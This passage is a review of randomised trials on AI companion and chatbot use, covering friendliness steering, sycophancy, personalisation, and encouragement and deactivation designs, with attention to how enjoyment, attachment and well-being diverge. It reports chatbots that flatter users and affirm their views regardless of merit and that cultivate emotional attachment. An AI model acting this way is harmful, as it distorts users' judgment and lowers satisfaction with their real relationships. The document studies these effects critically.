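| Plays word games | Does the conversation matter, or would any small daily pastime do? | Guingrich and Graziano |
| Talks to the same AI about hobbies | Does personal advice add anything to a pleasant chat? | Luettgau and colleagues |
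| Uses a general chatbot | Is a specialised app better than one that people may already have? | Kuta and colleagues |
| Uses an older version of the same chatbot | Does the new feature help? | The Woebot trial |
| Texts an unfamiliar student | Would the same daily effort do more good if it went to another person? | UBC |
| Attends group therapy | Can the chatbot do as well as an existing service? | The trial reported by ReachMD |

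## Measuring repeatedly: how enjoyment, attachment and well-being move apart over weeks

Joan's July rating of nine out of ten for her chatbot could mean that she has grown fond of it since January, or that she adored it at first and is getting tired of it. A second rating from January would show whether her score had risen or fallen, but not how it changed in between. If it fell from ten to nine, it might have dropped in the first week, when the novelty wore off, or it might still be falling.

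A trial that measures only at the start and the end can also miss short-lived changes. In the seven-day study of the AI companion Jessie, measuring only at those two points would have missed the relief that came with each session and had mostly faded by the next day.

How often to ask depends on the question. The best time to ask about enjoyment is straight after a conversation, before people forget what it was like. Attachment builds more slowly, so a weekly question is enough. Scales for loneliness and depression cover longer periods, so they suit the start and end of a trial. The WHO-5 well-being questionnaire covers the previous two weeks, so answers given a day apart overlap by thirteen days.

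Attrition can also create a false trend. Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 users rate it 8 and the other 40 rate it 4, for an average of 6.4. If half of those who rated it 4 leave, the average rises to 7, although nobody likes the chatbot any better. Evaluators can avoid this by tracking how each person's ratings change.

Ratings drift for reasons unrelated to the product, such as boredom with the questionnaire. In a randomised trial this drift affects every group, so the useful measure is whether the gap between the groups widens or narrows.

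### Five versions of one chatbot

In a four-week trial in 2025, Kirk and colleagues took measurements at each session, each week, and before and after the trial. Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday with a version of Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download and modify.

The researchers randomised three things. The main one was how far the chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user, ranging from a warm, emotional friend to an impersonal tool. They also randomised the topic, with half the participants discussing their own health, career or relationships and half debating British policy. Finally, half the participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

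Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. The steering vector is another list of numbers, which they trained on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. Adding the vector at the model's 31st layer made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely.

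A multiplier, λ, sets how strongly the vector affects the model. If *h* is the list of numbers at that layer and *v* is the vector, the rest of the computation uses *h* + λ*v* in place of *h*. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model is unchanged, and at 1 the shift towards friendliness is strongest.

Users can override written instructions, which would have been a simpler way to make a chatbot friendly or unfriendly. When simulated users in a test asked for a different style halfway through, chatbots that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered chatbots shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Participants in the trial therefore could not easily undo their treatment.

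The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier, meaning more inclined to affirm the user's views and actions regardless of merit. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the apparent effects of friendliness may therefore be due to sycophancy.

The main results compare the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones:

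| Measure | When people answered | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | After every conversation | 11 points higher at first, 4 points higher by the end |
| Mood after the conversation | Before and after every emotional conversation | 2.5 points better on average, but the benefit shrank |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | Every Friday | Grew over the month |
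| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (0–100) | Start and end of the month | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health | Start and end of the month | No difference (0.00 SD) |
| Social health | Start and end of the month | No clear difference (0.04 SD) |

### Less enjoyment and more attachment

After the first conversation, the friendlier, relationship-seeking chatbots led the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points on enjoyment. A product team that stopped measuring there would have chosen a relationship-seeking version. By the end of the month, most of that lead had gone, because people were enjoying the relationship-seeking versions less and the relationship-avoiding ones more.

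Over the same weeks, people with a friendlier chatbot became sadder on Fridays when the week's conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their measure of wanting. They also asked, at the start and end of the month, how likely people were to seek AI companionship in future. Friendlier chatbots raised this likelihood by 5.8 points (interval 3.2 to 8.5), and emotional conversations raised it by 7.5 compared with political ones. In a companion study, 1,506 other people had one session and answered the same question a month later. The friendlier chatbots had no clear effect on their answers, so a single-session experiment would have missed this effect too.

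The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, yet 44% of people did it. Some of them were probably just being polite, but the behaviour was consistent with the questionnaire answers, in which people who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100).

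On average, though, people who used relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions were about equally likely to say goodbye, because many users of the coldest version did. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions.

Because they tested five levels of friendliness, Kirk and colleagues could also see that engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at 0.5, and that people liked the friendliest version, at 1, less. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that gushes or claims to have had human experiences puts people off. A trial that compared only 0 with 1 would have underestimated how attached people can get to a moderately friendly chatbot.

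That moderate dose is close to what people were already using. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. The average was about 0.3, and newer models scored higher.

### Four profiles of liking and wanting

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting move in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two trends for each person: one for liking, from ratings after each conversation, and one for wanting, from the weekly question about separation. They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down:

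| | Wanted the AI more over time | Wanted the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| **Liked it more** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liked it less** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The largest group came to like the chatbot more and want it more, while 18.1% liked it less and wanted it less. Another 13.8% enjoyed it more but didn't mind when it stopped. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency.

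That 23.0% isn't good evidence of dependency by itself. Overall, 41.1% of people liked the chatbot less over time and 68.2% wanted it more. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.411 × 0.682) would show both by chance. The real share is lower because liking and wanting usually move together. The sorting is also crude, because it treats a tiny decline in liking the same as a large one and bases the trend in wanting on at most four answers per person.

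A more informative question is whether a friendlier chatbot led more people to fit the profile, because people were randomly assigned to a version. Kirk and colleagues report a number needed to harm of 23, meaning that one extra person would fit the profile for every 23 given the friendlier version. They calculate this number as 1 divided by the difference in risk between the two groups, so the difference must be about 1 ÷ 23, or 4.3 percentage points.

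They also report an odds ratio of 1.28. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and here the odds of the dependency profile were 1.28 times as high with a relationship-seeking chatbot. An odds ratio and a number needed to harm are enough to work out the two risks. A baseline risk of about 21% fits:

1. If 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding chatbot had the profile, their odds were 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266.
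2. The odds with a relationship-seeking chatbot were 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
3. Odds of 0.340 correspond to a risk of 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 25.4%.
4. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

These risks match the table, since 21% and 25.4% average roughly the 23.0% found in the whole trial. The number needed to harm depends heavily on the baseline. If only 5% of people had the profile to begin with, the same odds ratio would make it about 76.

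The figure of 23 is uncertain. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and got a p-value of 0.025. An ordinary 95% interval for the difference would therefore run from about zero to 9 percentage points, so the friendlier versions might affect anywhere from nobody to one extra person in every 11 or 12.

The evidence is stronger for the combination that most resembles a companion app. The odds of the outcome were 1.70 times as high among people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot as among people who had political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one, and the number needed to harm was 11. Together, these figures correspond to a risk of about 27% in the first group and about 18% in the second.

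"Harm" here means only that a person's two ratings moved in opposite directions. This can happen without anyone becoming lonelier or more depressed, so a company or regulator shouldn't conclude that one person in 23 was injured.

### Emotional and social health after a month

Kirk and colleagues measured welfare with standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. They combined the answers to the 23 questions into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

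The friendlier versions made no measurable difference to emotional health (0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05). On the WHO-5, where a typical standard deviation is about 20 points, an effect at either end of that interval would be one point out of 100. Social health was 0.04 SD better with the friendlier versions, but the interval includes zero (−0.02 to 0.10).

In this trial, people found one kind of chatbot more engaging and became more attached to it, but after a month they were no better off than people who used the other kind. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out any meaningful average benefit, which none of the smaller chatbot trials could do.

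However, the participants were ordinary adults, and many had little distress or loneliness to relieve. Kirk and colleagues also tested a general-purpose chatbot, used for a few minutes a day, so the result does not apply to a product built for therapy, such as Therabot.

In the emotional conversations, people's mood was 2.5 points higher after talking to a friendlier chatbot, but this benefit shrank by about 0.12 points per session, or more than two points over twenty sessions.

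The topic of conversation had a small effect on emotional health. After a month, people who had discussed their own problems scored 0.06 SD lower than people who had debated policy (interval −0.11 to −0.01), although emotional conversations were more engaging at first.

This dip may have appeared because participants filled in the final questionnaires straight after their last conversation, when half of them had just been talking about their troubles. In the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, a similar dip had disappeared by the follow-up. A follow-up a week after the last conversation would have shown whether the low mood lasted.

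All of these comparisons are between people who talked to an AI every weekday. Kirk and colleagues also compared the month-long group with the 1,506 people who had a single session, to find out whether a month of conversations was better than almost none. Emotional health was about the same as in the single-session group after a month of emotional conversations (0.01 SD higher, interval −0.04 to 0.07), but higher after a month of political ones. They suggest that emotional conversations did no direct damage but took up time that people could have spent on something better for them.

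That interpretation should be treated with caution because participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Both groups came from the same pool, but people willing to commit to twenty sessions may have differed from those who signed up for one. The month-long group also had daily contact and a routine, either of which could have raised their scores regardless of what they talked about.

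The published figures for political conversations also contain a mistake. The paper gives their advantage over a single session as 0.09 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. The estimate should be in the middle of an interval of this kind, but the middle of this one is 0.165. The other results fit 0.09 better than 0.165. Political conversations were 0.06 SD ahead of emotional ones, which were 0.01 SD ahead of the single session, and this suggests an advantage of about 0.07. If the true interval is as wide as the one for emotional conversations, it runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.15. That would still be above zero, but the published upper figure of 0.25 is not reliable enough to quote.

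### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

The steering vector changed friendliness and flattery together, so measuring the effect of flattery alone requires another trial. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI for three weeks.

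All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic version supported whatever the user thought, the challenging version pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning, and the neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides. GPT-4o tends to flatter people even when it isn't instructed to, so the researchers ran every neutral reply through the model again to remove approving language.

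People in the chatbot groups had four conversations a week about personal matters. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Flattery can do more harm in these conversations than in one about recipes, so the effects may be larger than in everyday use.

After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood than those who used the neutral one, found the conversation more helpful, and were more inclined to follow the advice. The feeling of being understood kept growing over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no record of earlier sessions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood by the friendlier chatbot as the month went on, so this trend may depend on the model or on how researchers ask about it.

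In the weekly surveys, participants rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. This measures satisfaction with other people, not with the chatbot, so it counts as a welfare outcome. The sycophantic group averaged 5.51 out of 7 and the neutral group 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD. The same gap would appear if about one person in five rated their social life one point lower.

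People in the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others (a difference of −0.03 SD), so displacement doesn't explain the result. An evaluator who counted only meetings and phone calls would have found nothing wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard that friends and family had to meet. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in social satisfaction between the two groups. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers randomised which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt. Someone who has fallen out with a friend will probably feel both less understood by people and less satisfied with them, whichever chatbot they use.

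A separate experiment with 592 people gives the explanation some support. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26 SD). The experiment didn't check how later conversations with those friends, relatives or partners went.

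The evidence for the drop in social satisfaction is weaker than that for the chatbot ratings. The researchers had planned to measure social satisfaction, but only as an exploratory outcome. The primary outcomes included how understood people felt by others and how willing they were to admit they might be wrong, and neither differed clearly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Mood and well-being did not differ either. On another primary outcome, people with the sycophantic chatbot came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring its advice over that of friends and family.

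It also isn't clear that the sycophantic chatbot made anyone less satisfied with their social lives than they would have been without AI. The neutral chatbot might instead have raised satisfaction by encouraging people to see the other side of an argument. A comparison with the group that had no AI could settle this, but the main paper gives no results for that group. It also had no weekly ratings, because its members filled in surveys only at the start and end. It is safe to conclude only that sycophantic AI left people less satisfied with their social lives than neutral AI did.

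A future trial should ask the no-AI group the same weekly questions and check whether dropout differs between groups. In this trial, about 16% of people in the chatbot groups missed at least one session, while 10% of the no-AI group missed at least one of the two surveys.

### Which chatbot people choose

In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and pick the one they most wanted to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random.

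They mostly said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective.

This is a fair test of first impressions, but each conversation lasted only three turns. Different people spent three weeks with a chatbot, so we can't tell from this experiment whether those who prefer flattery are the ones whose social satisfaction suffers. Researchers could find out by asking people to choose a chatbot at the start of a three-week trial, assigning one at random regardless of their choice, and asking them to choose again at the end. If many people switched to the neutral chatbot, their first choice would have poorly predicted even their own later preferences.

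### Chatbots that know the user

Companies increasingly give chatbots a memory or access to personal information, which might strengthen attachment. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, Google DeepMind, September 2026) tested two ways of doing this in a trial. Participants asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third group's had no information about them. The results cover the 992 people who finished all five sessions and passed the attention checks.

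Personalisation made little difference to how people felt about the chatbot. They felt closer to it each day and found it more useful and competent, at much the same rate in all three groups. If a company launches a memory feature and closeness ratings rise over the next week, the rise is therefore not evidence that the feature caused it.

The first day's results would also have been misleading. People with either personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice at first, by 0.35–0.41 SD. By the fifth day, this difference had shrunk by about half in the group with questionnaire profiles. The memory group's chatbot had no memories yet on the first day, so they can't explain that group's initial reluctance. Akbulut and colleagues suspect the cause was the instructions on how to personalise, which both chatbots had from the start.

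People's behavior also differed from what they reported. The three groups described their conversations as equally intimate, but in the transcripts, the amount of personal information people shared grew faster when their chatbot had a memory. Evaluators worried about privacy should therefore count disclosures as well as ask about them.

Most worryingly, after five days, participants with the memory-based or the non-personalised chatbot were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. Participants whose chatbot used a questionnaire profile showed no such drop. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a profile seems more like a machine, so people don't see it as a replacement for a friend.

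The drop is hard to interpret because every group used a chatbot. Five days of thinking about boundaries and strained relationships might make anyone warier of asking friends for help. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence, but it was clear only for experts and borderline for friends.

The trial reported no measure of loneliness or well-being, so it can't show whether well-being diverged from enjoyment or attachment. Kirk and colleagues did measure loneliness and well-being, and in their trial a month with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations made no difference to emotional or social health.

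Memory may also have effects that a trial of personalisation alone would miss. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research into sycophancy over long periods of use, which earlier evaluations had largely ignored. If a chatbot flatters people more as it learns about them, a company that adds memory to make its product more useful could end up with something closer to the sycophantic version that Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

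Five days may also be too short to see how people relate to a companion in the long run. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people who already had an AI companion to chat with an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. About a quarter dropped out, and the study measured perceptions of the chatbot, not whether people were better off. But it suggests that the first two weeks of a trial mostly capture how people get to know a chatbot, and that an evaluator studying an established relationship should keep measuring after that.

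### Is fading enjoyment a bad sign?

A defender of companion chatbots could reply that this is normal. A new friend or job is also less exciting after a month, and most people don't conclude that it is bad for them. Missing someone is normal too. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, in an account of De Freitas's work on attachment to AI, lists distress at separation as one of four ordinary markers of attachment, along with wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. On this view, a happily married couple might also like each other's company a little less after a year than on their honeymoon, and miss it more.

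This objection is partly right. Falling enjoyment and growing attachment don't prove that a product is harmful, and four weeks of ratings aren't enough to justify calling the combination "dependency". The friendlier chatbots were also still rated more engaging at the end of the month. If their lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared in a little over two more weeks. But novelty usually fades quickly at first and then more slowly, so the lead might just as easily have settled at three or four points.

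Novelty doesn't explain everything, though, because participants came to like the relationship-avoiding versions more over time. All five versions were new to them, so fading novelty alone should have made them like every version less. Participants may just have needed time to get used to a colder chatbot, but even so, the first week's results overstated how much they would later prefer the friendly one.

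The last marker on the Harvard list is the most useful for telling a good attachment from a bad one, because a good attachment should have benefits outside the relationship. Someone with a good friend usually has more confidence with other people and somebody to call in a crisis, long after the excitement has worn off. Researchers can test for such benefits in a trial by measuring loneliness, social contact and satisfaction with other people. The results so far are discouraging. Friendlier chatbots did not improve social health over a month, and people who used a flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one.

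A month may be too short for such benefits to develop, since few human friendships change someone's life in four weeks. A lonely person who went looking for a chatbot might also gain more than these paid participants did. If this defense is right, then in longer trials with lonely people, enjoyment should level off instead of continuing to fall, and loneliness scores should improve while people are still attached.

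## Assigning use or taking it away: experiments in everyday life

In the month-long trials, researchers set up the chatbots and chose the timetable for using them. Outside a trial, people open ChatGPT or a companion app when they feel like it. The easiest way to study them is to compare people who use AI for company with people who don't. In France, 40% of those who use AI for emotional or relationship purposes always or often feel lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else, according to CRÉDOC, an institute that surveys living conditions.

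This gap could mean that AI makes people lonely, or that lonely people turn to AI. CRÉDOC also found that 17% of people with four or five complaints from a list that includes insomnia, back pain and depression use AI in this way, compared with 6% of people with none. Chatbot use is unlikely to account for much of the back pain, so at least part of the gap probably comes from differences in who starts using AI.

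Two kinds of experiment can avoid this problem. To measure the effect of starting to use a product, researchers can use an encouragement design, in which they ask a random half of the participants to start using it and leave the others alone. In a deactivation design, they recruit people who already use the product and pay a random half to stop for a while, which shows how it had been affecting them.

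### Whose lives each design describes

Some people will ignore the researchers' request. Suppose researchers ask 5,000 people to talk to a chatbot every day, and 55% of them do. Another 5,000 people get no request, but 5% of them do so anyway. After a month, loneliness is 0.05 SD higher in the group that got the request. This difference is the intention-to-treat effect. The request changed the behaviour of half the group (55% − 5%). If it affected loneliness only through the conversations, the effect on the people who changed their behaviour was 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 0.10 SD.

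That figure applies only to people who started because somebody asked them to. The 5% who would have talked to a chatbot anyway are in both groups and behave the same way in each, so they don't contribute to the difference. A companion company would say that those 5% are its customers and that the trial measured the effect on other people.

Deactivation experiments recruit existing users, so they will become more useful as people who have never used AI become harder to find. But they can't show how those users would be living if they had never started. If Joan's sister stopped ringing because Joan was always busy with her chatbot, the calls may not resume within two weeks of Joan giving it up. A short deactivation could miss harm that took months to build. It could also exaggerate a benefit, because people who know they will get the product back in a fortnight can put off whatever they needed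 it for.

### Asking French adults to confide in an AI

The largest encouragement trial so far is the French one designed to detect very small effects. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with a generative AI tool for 28 days. According to the trial's *Questionnaire*, people could talk about their day, feelings, goals or worries for any length of time. They chose the tool themselves, and a short video showed beginners how to use one.

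The control group carried on as usual but also noted each day whether they had discussed anything personal with an AI, so the daily note-taking can't explain a difference between the groups. The researchers never saw the conversations and relied on participants to report how many days they had followed their instructions.

In the 12,365-person trial, the request substantially increased people's use of AI for social and emotional purposes. It also made them lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. They also spent less time with friends and family, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) Fortune article on the trial, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. On average they still rated the conversations as pleasant, so satisfaction and welfare diverged.

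The people who had been asked to chat also rated their conversations as more pleasant than the control group did. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the question applied only to people who had had personal conversations with an AI, and those in the control group had chosen to have them, perhaps on their worst days. Someone who chats on an ordinary day because a researcher asked will probably have a more pleasant conversation than someone who opens ChatGPT after an argument. Osmonbekov also writes that people thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human, but the questionnaire didn't ask about that.

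The paper's abstract reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and a trial this large can detect effects that hardly anyone would notice. For example, loneliness would rise by 0.05 SD if one person in thirteen moved up one step on one of the three loneliness questions. The headline "AI makes people lonelier" could be accurate even if the effect were this small.

Small effects would also explain why the much smaller trials by UBC and by Guingrich and Graziano found no clear effect of a chatbot on loneliness.

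### Brooding and staying in

In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan they registered before the trial, Fréget and colleagues described two ways in which the conversations might affect how people felt and two ways in which they might affect people's social lives. Each came with predictions:

| Mechanism | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Support: talking helps people to reflect and cope | Less loneliness and depression, higher life satisfaction | The reverse |
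| Rumination: talking keeps people's attention on their problems | More loneliness and depression, life satisfaction flat or lower | As predicted |
| Complement: people who cope better see more of others | Fewer meals alone, more meetings with friends and relatives | The reverse |
| Substitution: AI is an easier alternative to company | More meals alone, fewer meetings | As predicted |

The results best fit rumination and substitution, but they can't show how much each contributed. Brooding may lead people to stop going out, or they may stop going out first, become lonely and then brood. Fréget suggested to Fortune that an AI conversation may prolong rumination or reinforce a grievance, and so leave someone "slightly less inclined to go out". In that case, brooding would have caused the rise in dinners eaten alone. A questionnaire on rumination could have helped to tell these explanations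 apart, but the trial didn't include one.

Conversations with ChatGPT in this trial could last just two minutes, so they are unlikely to have left people too little time for friends. If AI did replace company, it more likely did so by making people want company less. Someone who has already told a chatbot about a dreadful day at work may feel less need to ring a friend about it.

The plan also included a more specific form of substitution, in which the AI takes the user's side in a quarrel and makes it harder to resolve. Participants who had discussed conflicts rated, from 0 to 10, how far the AI had sided with them. This rating alone can't show whether the AI made a quarrel harder to resolve, because people in the most bitter quarrels may also give the AI the most one-sided accounts. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial is better evidence because they randomised how much the chatbot agreed.

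The AI may also have contributed little to this result. The researchers asked people to dwell on their personal lives every day for four weeks, and the control group had no equivalent task. Writing about the same subjects in a diary might have made people just as gloomy. The topic also seemed to matter slightly in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where people who discussed their own problems ended up a little worse off than those who debated politics. Adding a third group that wrote in a diary using the same prompts would separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the topic.

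### Chatting because a researcher asked

People who choose to talk to an AI usually have something to talk about, but a participant assigned to do so may have nothing to say on day nineteen and go looking for a worry to fill the time. The French results may therefore overstate the harm of ordinary use. They could also understate it, because the trial asked for only one brief conversation a day, while people who choose to confide in an AI may do so for hours.

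Some trials assign a minimum amount of use and let people decide how much more they want. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks and recorded how long they spent. The researchers randomised whether people typed or spoke and what kind of conversation they had, so comparisons between those conditions are experimental. They did not randomise the extra time, so if the heaviest users turned out to be the loneliest, we would not know whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first, as with the CRÉDOC survey.

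The French participants also knew what the researchers had asked them to do. Anyone who wanted to please the researchers would more likely have reported feeling better, so politeness can't easily explain the results. But the order of the questions may have affected them somewhat. In the first survey, people rated their life satisfaction and loneliness before answering any questions about AI. In the second, the AI questions came first, and anyone who had used AI had to say how often they turned to it for emotional support in hard times, or for friendly conversation when nobody else was available.

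A few minutes after those questions, the same people rated how lonely they were. More people in the treatment group would have answered the questions, because people who hadn't used AI skipped them. Being reminded that nobody was available might well raise a loneliness score slightly, and the effect to be explained may itself be tiny. The reminder is much less likely to change how many dinners someone remembers eating alone, so the dinner counts are some of the most useful evidence in the trial.

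### Paying people to stop

Economists ran deactivation experiments on social media before anyone tried them on AI assistants. The best-known example is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), in which Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site temporarily. The users put a high price on Facebook, but their well-being improved slightly without it. An evaluator who looked only at that price would have concluded that Facebook was making its users' lives much better.

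Zhao, Wang and colleagues applied the method to 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Zhao told PsyPost that many experiments had already studied people starting to use AI, and that her team wanted to study sustained use (Dolan, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, 2026).

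The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. People who complied earned a bonus of $80 for the 14 days or $5.71 for the one day. The one-day break made it harder for people in the control group to guess which group they were in. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from a phone or another computer. It couldn't detect the use of other assistants on a phone, so the researchers relied on people's honesty about that.

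| Outcome | Fourteen-day break compared with one-day break |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 SD lower |
| In-person interactions | 0.18 SD more frequent |
| Social support | 0.10 SD higher |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | No clear difference (0.14 SD higher, p = 0.053) |
| Daily time spent socialising | No clear difference on average (0.13 SD higher, p = 0.077), but the gap grew over the fortnight |
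| Daily time spent working | No clear difference |
| Mood and general well-being | No clear difference |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | 0.16 SD lower |

The published p-value implies a 95% interval for loneliness from about 0.19 to 0.01 SD lower. The estimate of 0.10 SD is about one point on the 20-item loneliness scale, which has a 60-point range and a typical standard deviation of about 10 points. Dolan notes that the researchers had planned the trial to detect 0.30 SD. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, its significant results tend to exaggerate that effect. Here an estimate had to reach roughly 0.09 SD to count as significant, so if the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant reduction would be an overestimate.

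### Who was missing at the end

The trial's biggest weakness is attrition. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group. The researchers had hoped that giving the control group a one-day break would keep dropout rates similar, but people in that group probably dropped out more because they had much less money to gain by continuing.

A method called Lee bounds shows how much this could matter, and Fréget and colleagues planned to use it if dropout in their own trial was uneven. Applied roughly to the final survey in the ChatGPT trial, it goes like this:

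1. If the two-week group had lost people at the same rate as the control group, about 227 of its members would have finished. In fact 263 did, so there are about 36 extra people.
2. Nobody knows who those 36 are. Suppose first that they are the 36 least lonely people in the group. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing them raises the group's average loneliness by about 0.25 SD.
3. Now suppose they are the 36 loneliest. Removing them lowers the average by the same amount.
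4. An apparent reduction of 0.10 SD could therefore be anything from an increase of 0.15 SD to a reduction of 0.35 SD.

Both extremes are far-fetched, because people drop out of surveys for many reasons besides loneliness. Adjusting for people's starting scores would also narrow the range. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave more weight to finishers who resembled the people who had left. That correction works if finishers and dropouts differ only in ways the researchers measured. It can't account for a control participant who left because her social life had suddenly improved.

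The $80 may also have affected the results. An extra $75 pays for a few lunches with friends, and people might feel proud of finishing a difficult fortnight. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, which they hadn't reported at the end of the break. A future trial could pay the control group the same total for completing its surveys, which would also give people a reason to stay in the trial.

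At that follow-up, the two-week group reported spending less time using AI than the control group did (0.43 SD less). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not clearly differ in messages sent or time spent. The records are noisy and cover only ChatGPT, so the self-reports may be right. But people may also have understated their AI use because the researchers had just paid them to give it up. If so, their answers about loneliness may also be biased.

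### Recipes from a chatbot or from a relative

Zhao and colleagues think that AI displaces small exchanges between people. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe may ask a relative, and the two may then talk about other things. In written answers at the end of the break, 41.5% of the two-week group described better social interactions and 42.3% described little or no change. Only 7.7% mentioned going to other people for something they would otherwise have got from AI. Another 9.2% attributed the improvement to more free time or fewer distractions.

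The increase in contact with others supports displacement, and it came from random assignment. The evidence that more contact then reduced loneliness is weaker. People who were socialising more after a week tended to be less lonely at the end, but the researchers didn't randomise how much anyone socialised. A person whose loneliness is lifting for some other reason will probably go out more too.

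Giving up AI had no larger effect on loneliness for people who spent more time on it each day. This counts against the explanation that AI takes the place of human contact, because the heaviest users should then gain most from giving it up. The effect was larger for people with older accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. People who signed up early may also differ in other ways, such as having jobs that involve more time alone at a computer.

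These results have limited bearing on companion chatbots. Of the participants, 84.4% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, a fifth had never used it socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. We can learn little about losing a confidant from studying people who lost a tool for writing emails. A lonely widower who loses his evening chats might call his daughter, or he might talk to no one. The study is also a weak example of people liking a product that doesn't help them. Daily use is a sign of approval, but these participants mostly approved of ChatGPT as a help with their work, and it may have helped them with that.

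The trial shows that an evaluator should measure social contact even when a product has nothing to do with companionship. Its results also fit the French results, since people became lonelier and saw less of others when they added AI, and the reverse happened when they gave it up. The two trials had different participants, uses of AI and weaknesses, so the same mistake is unlikely to explain both results. Neither trial studied people who had chosen a companion product.

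### What a price can show

Someone might demand a lot of money to give up a service even if it makes them feel slightly worse. Facebook is useful for finding out about a party or selling a sofa, and neither benefit may show up in answers to a question about happiness. People also lose more by leaving alone while all their friends stay than by leaving together. And they may be wrong about how they would feel without the service.

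If a good life means getting what one wants, the payment a person would accept to give up a product is close to a direct measure of welfare, provided they know what life without it would be like. If welfare is pleasant experience, that price is only a prediction of how they would feel without the product, and a deactivation trial can test it. Researchers can ask for the price again after the break. If Joan wanted €50 to give up her chatbot for a week and would do it again for €15, much of the first price was probably habit or a wrong guess about how much she would miss it.

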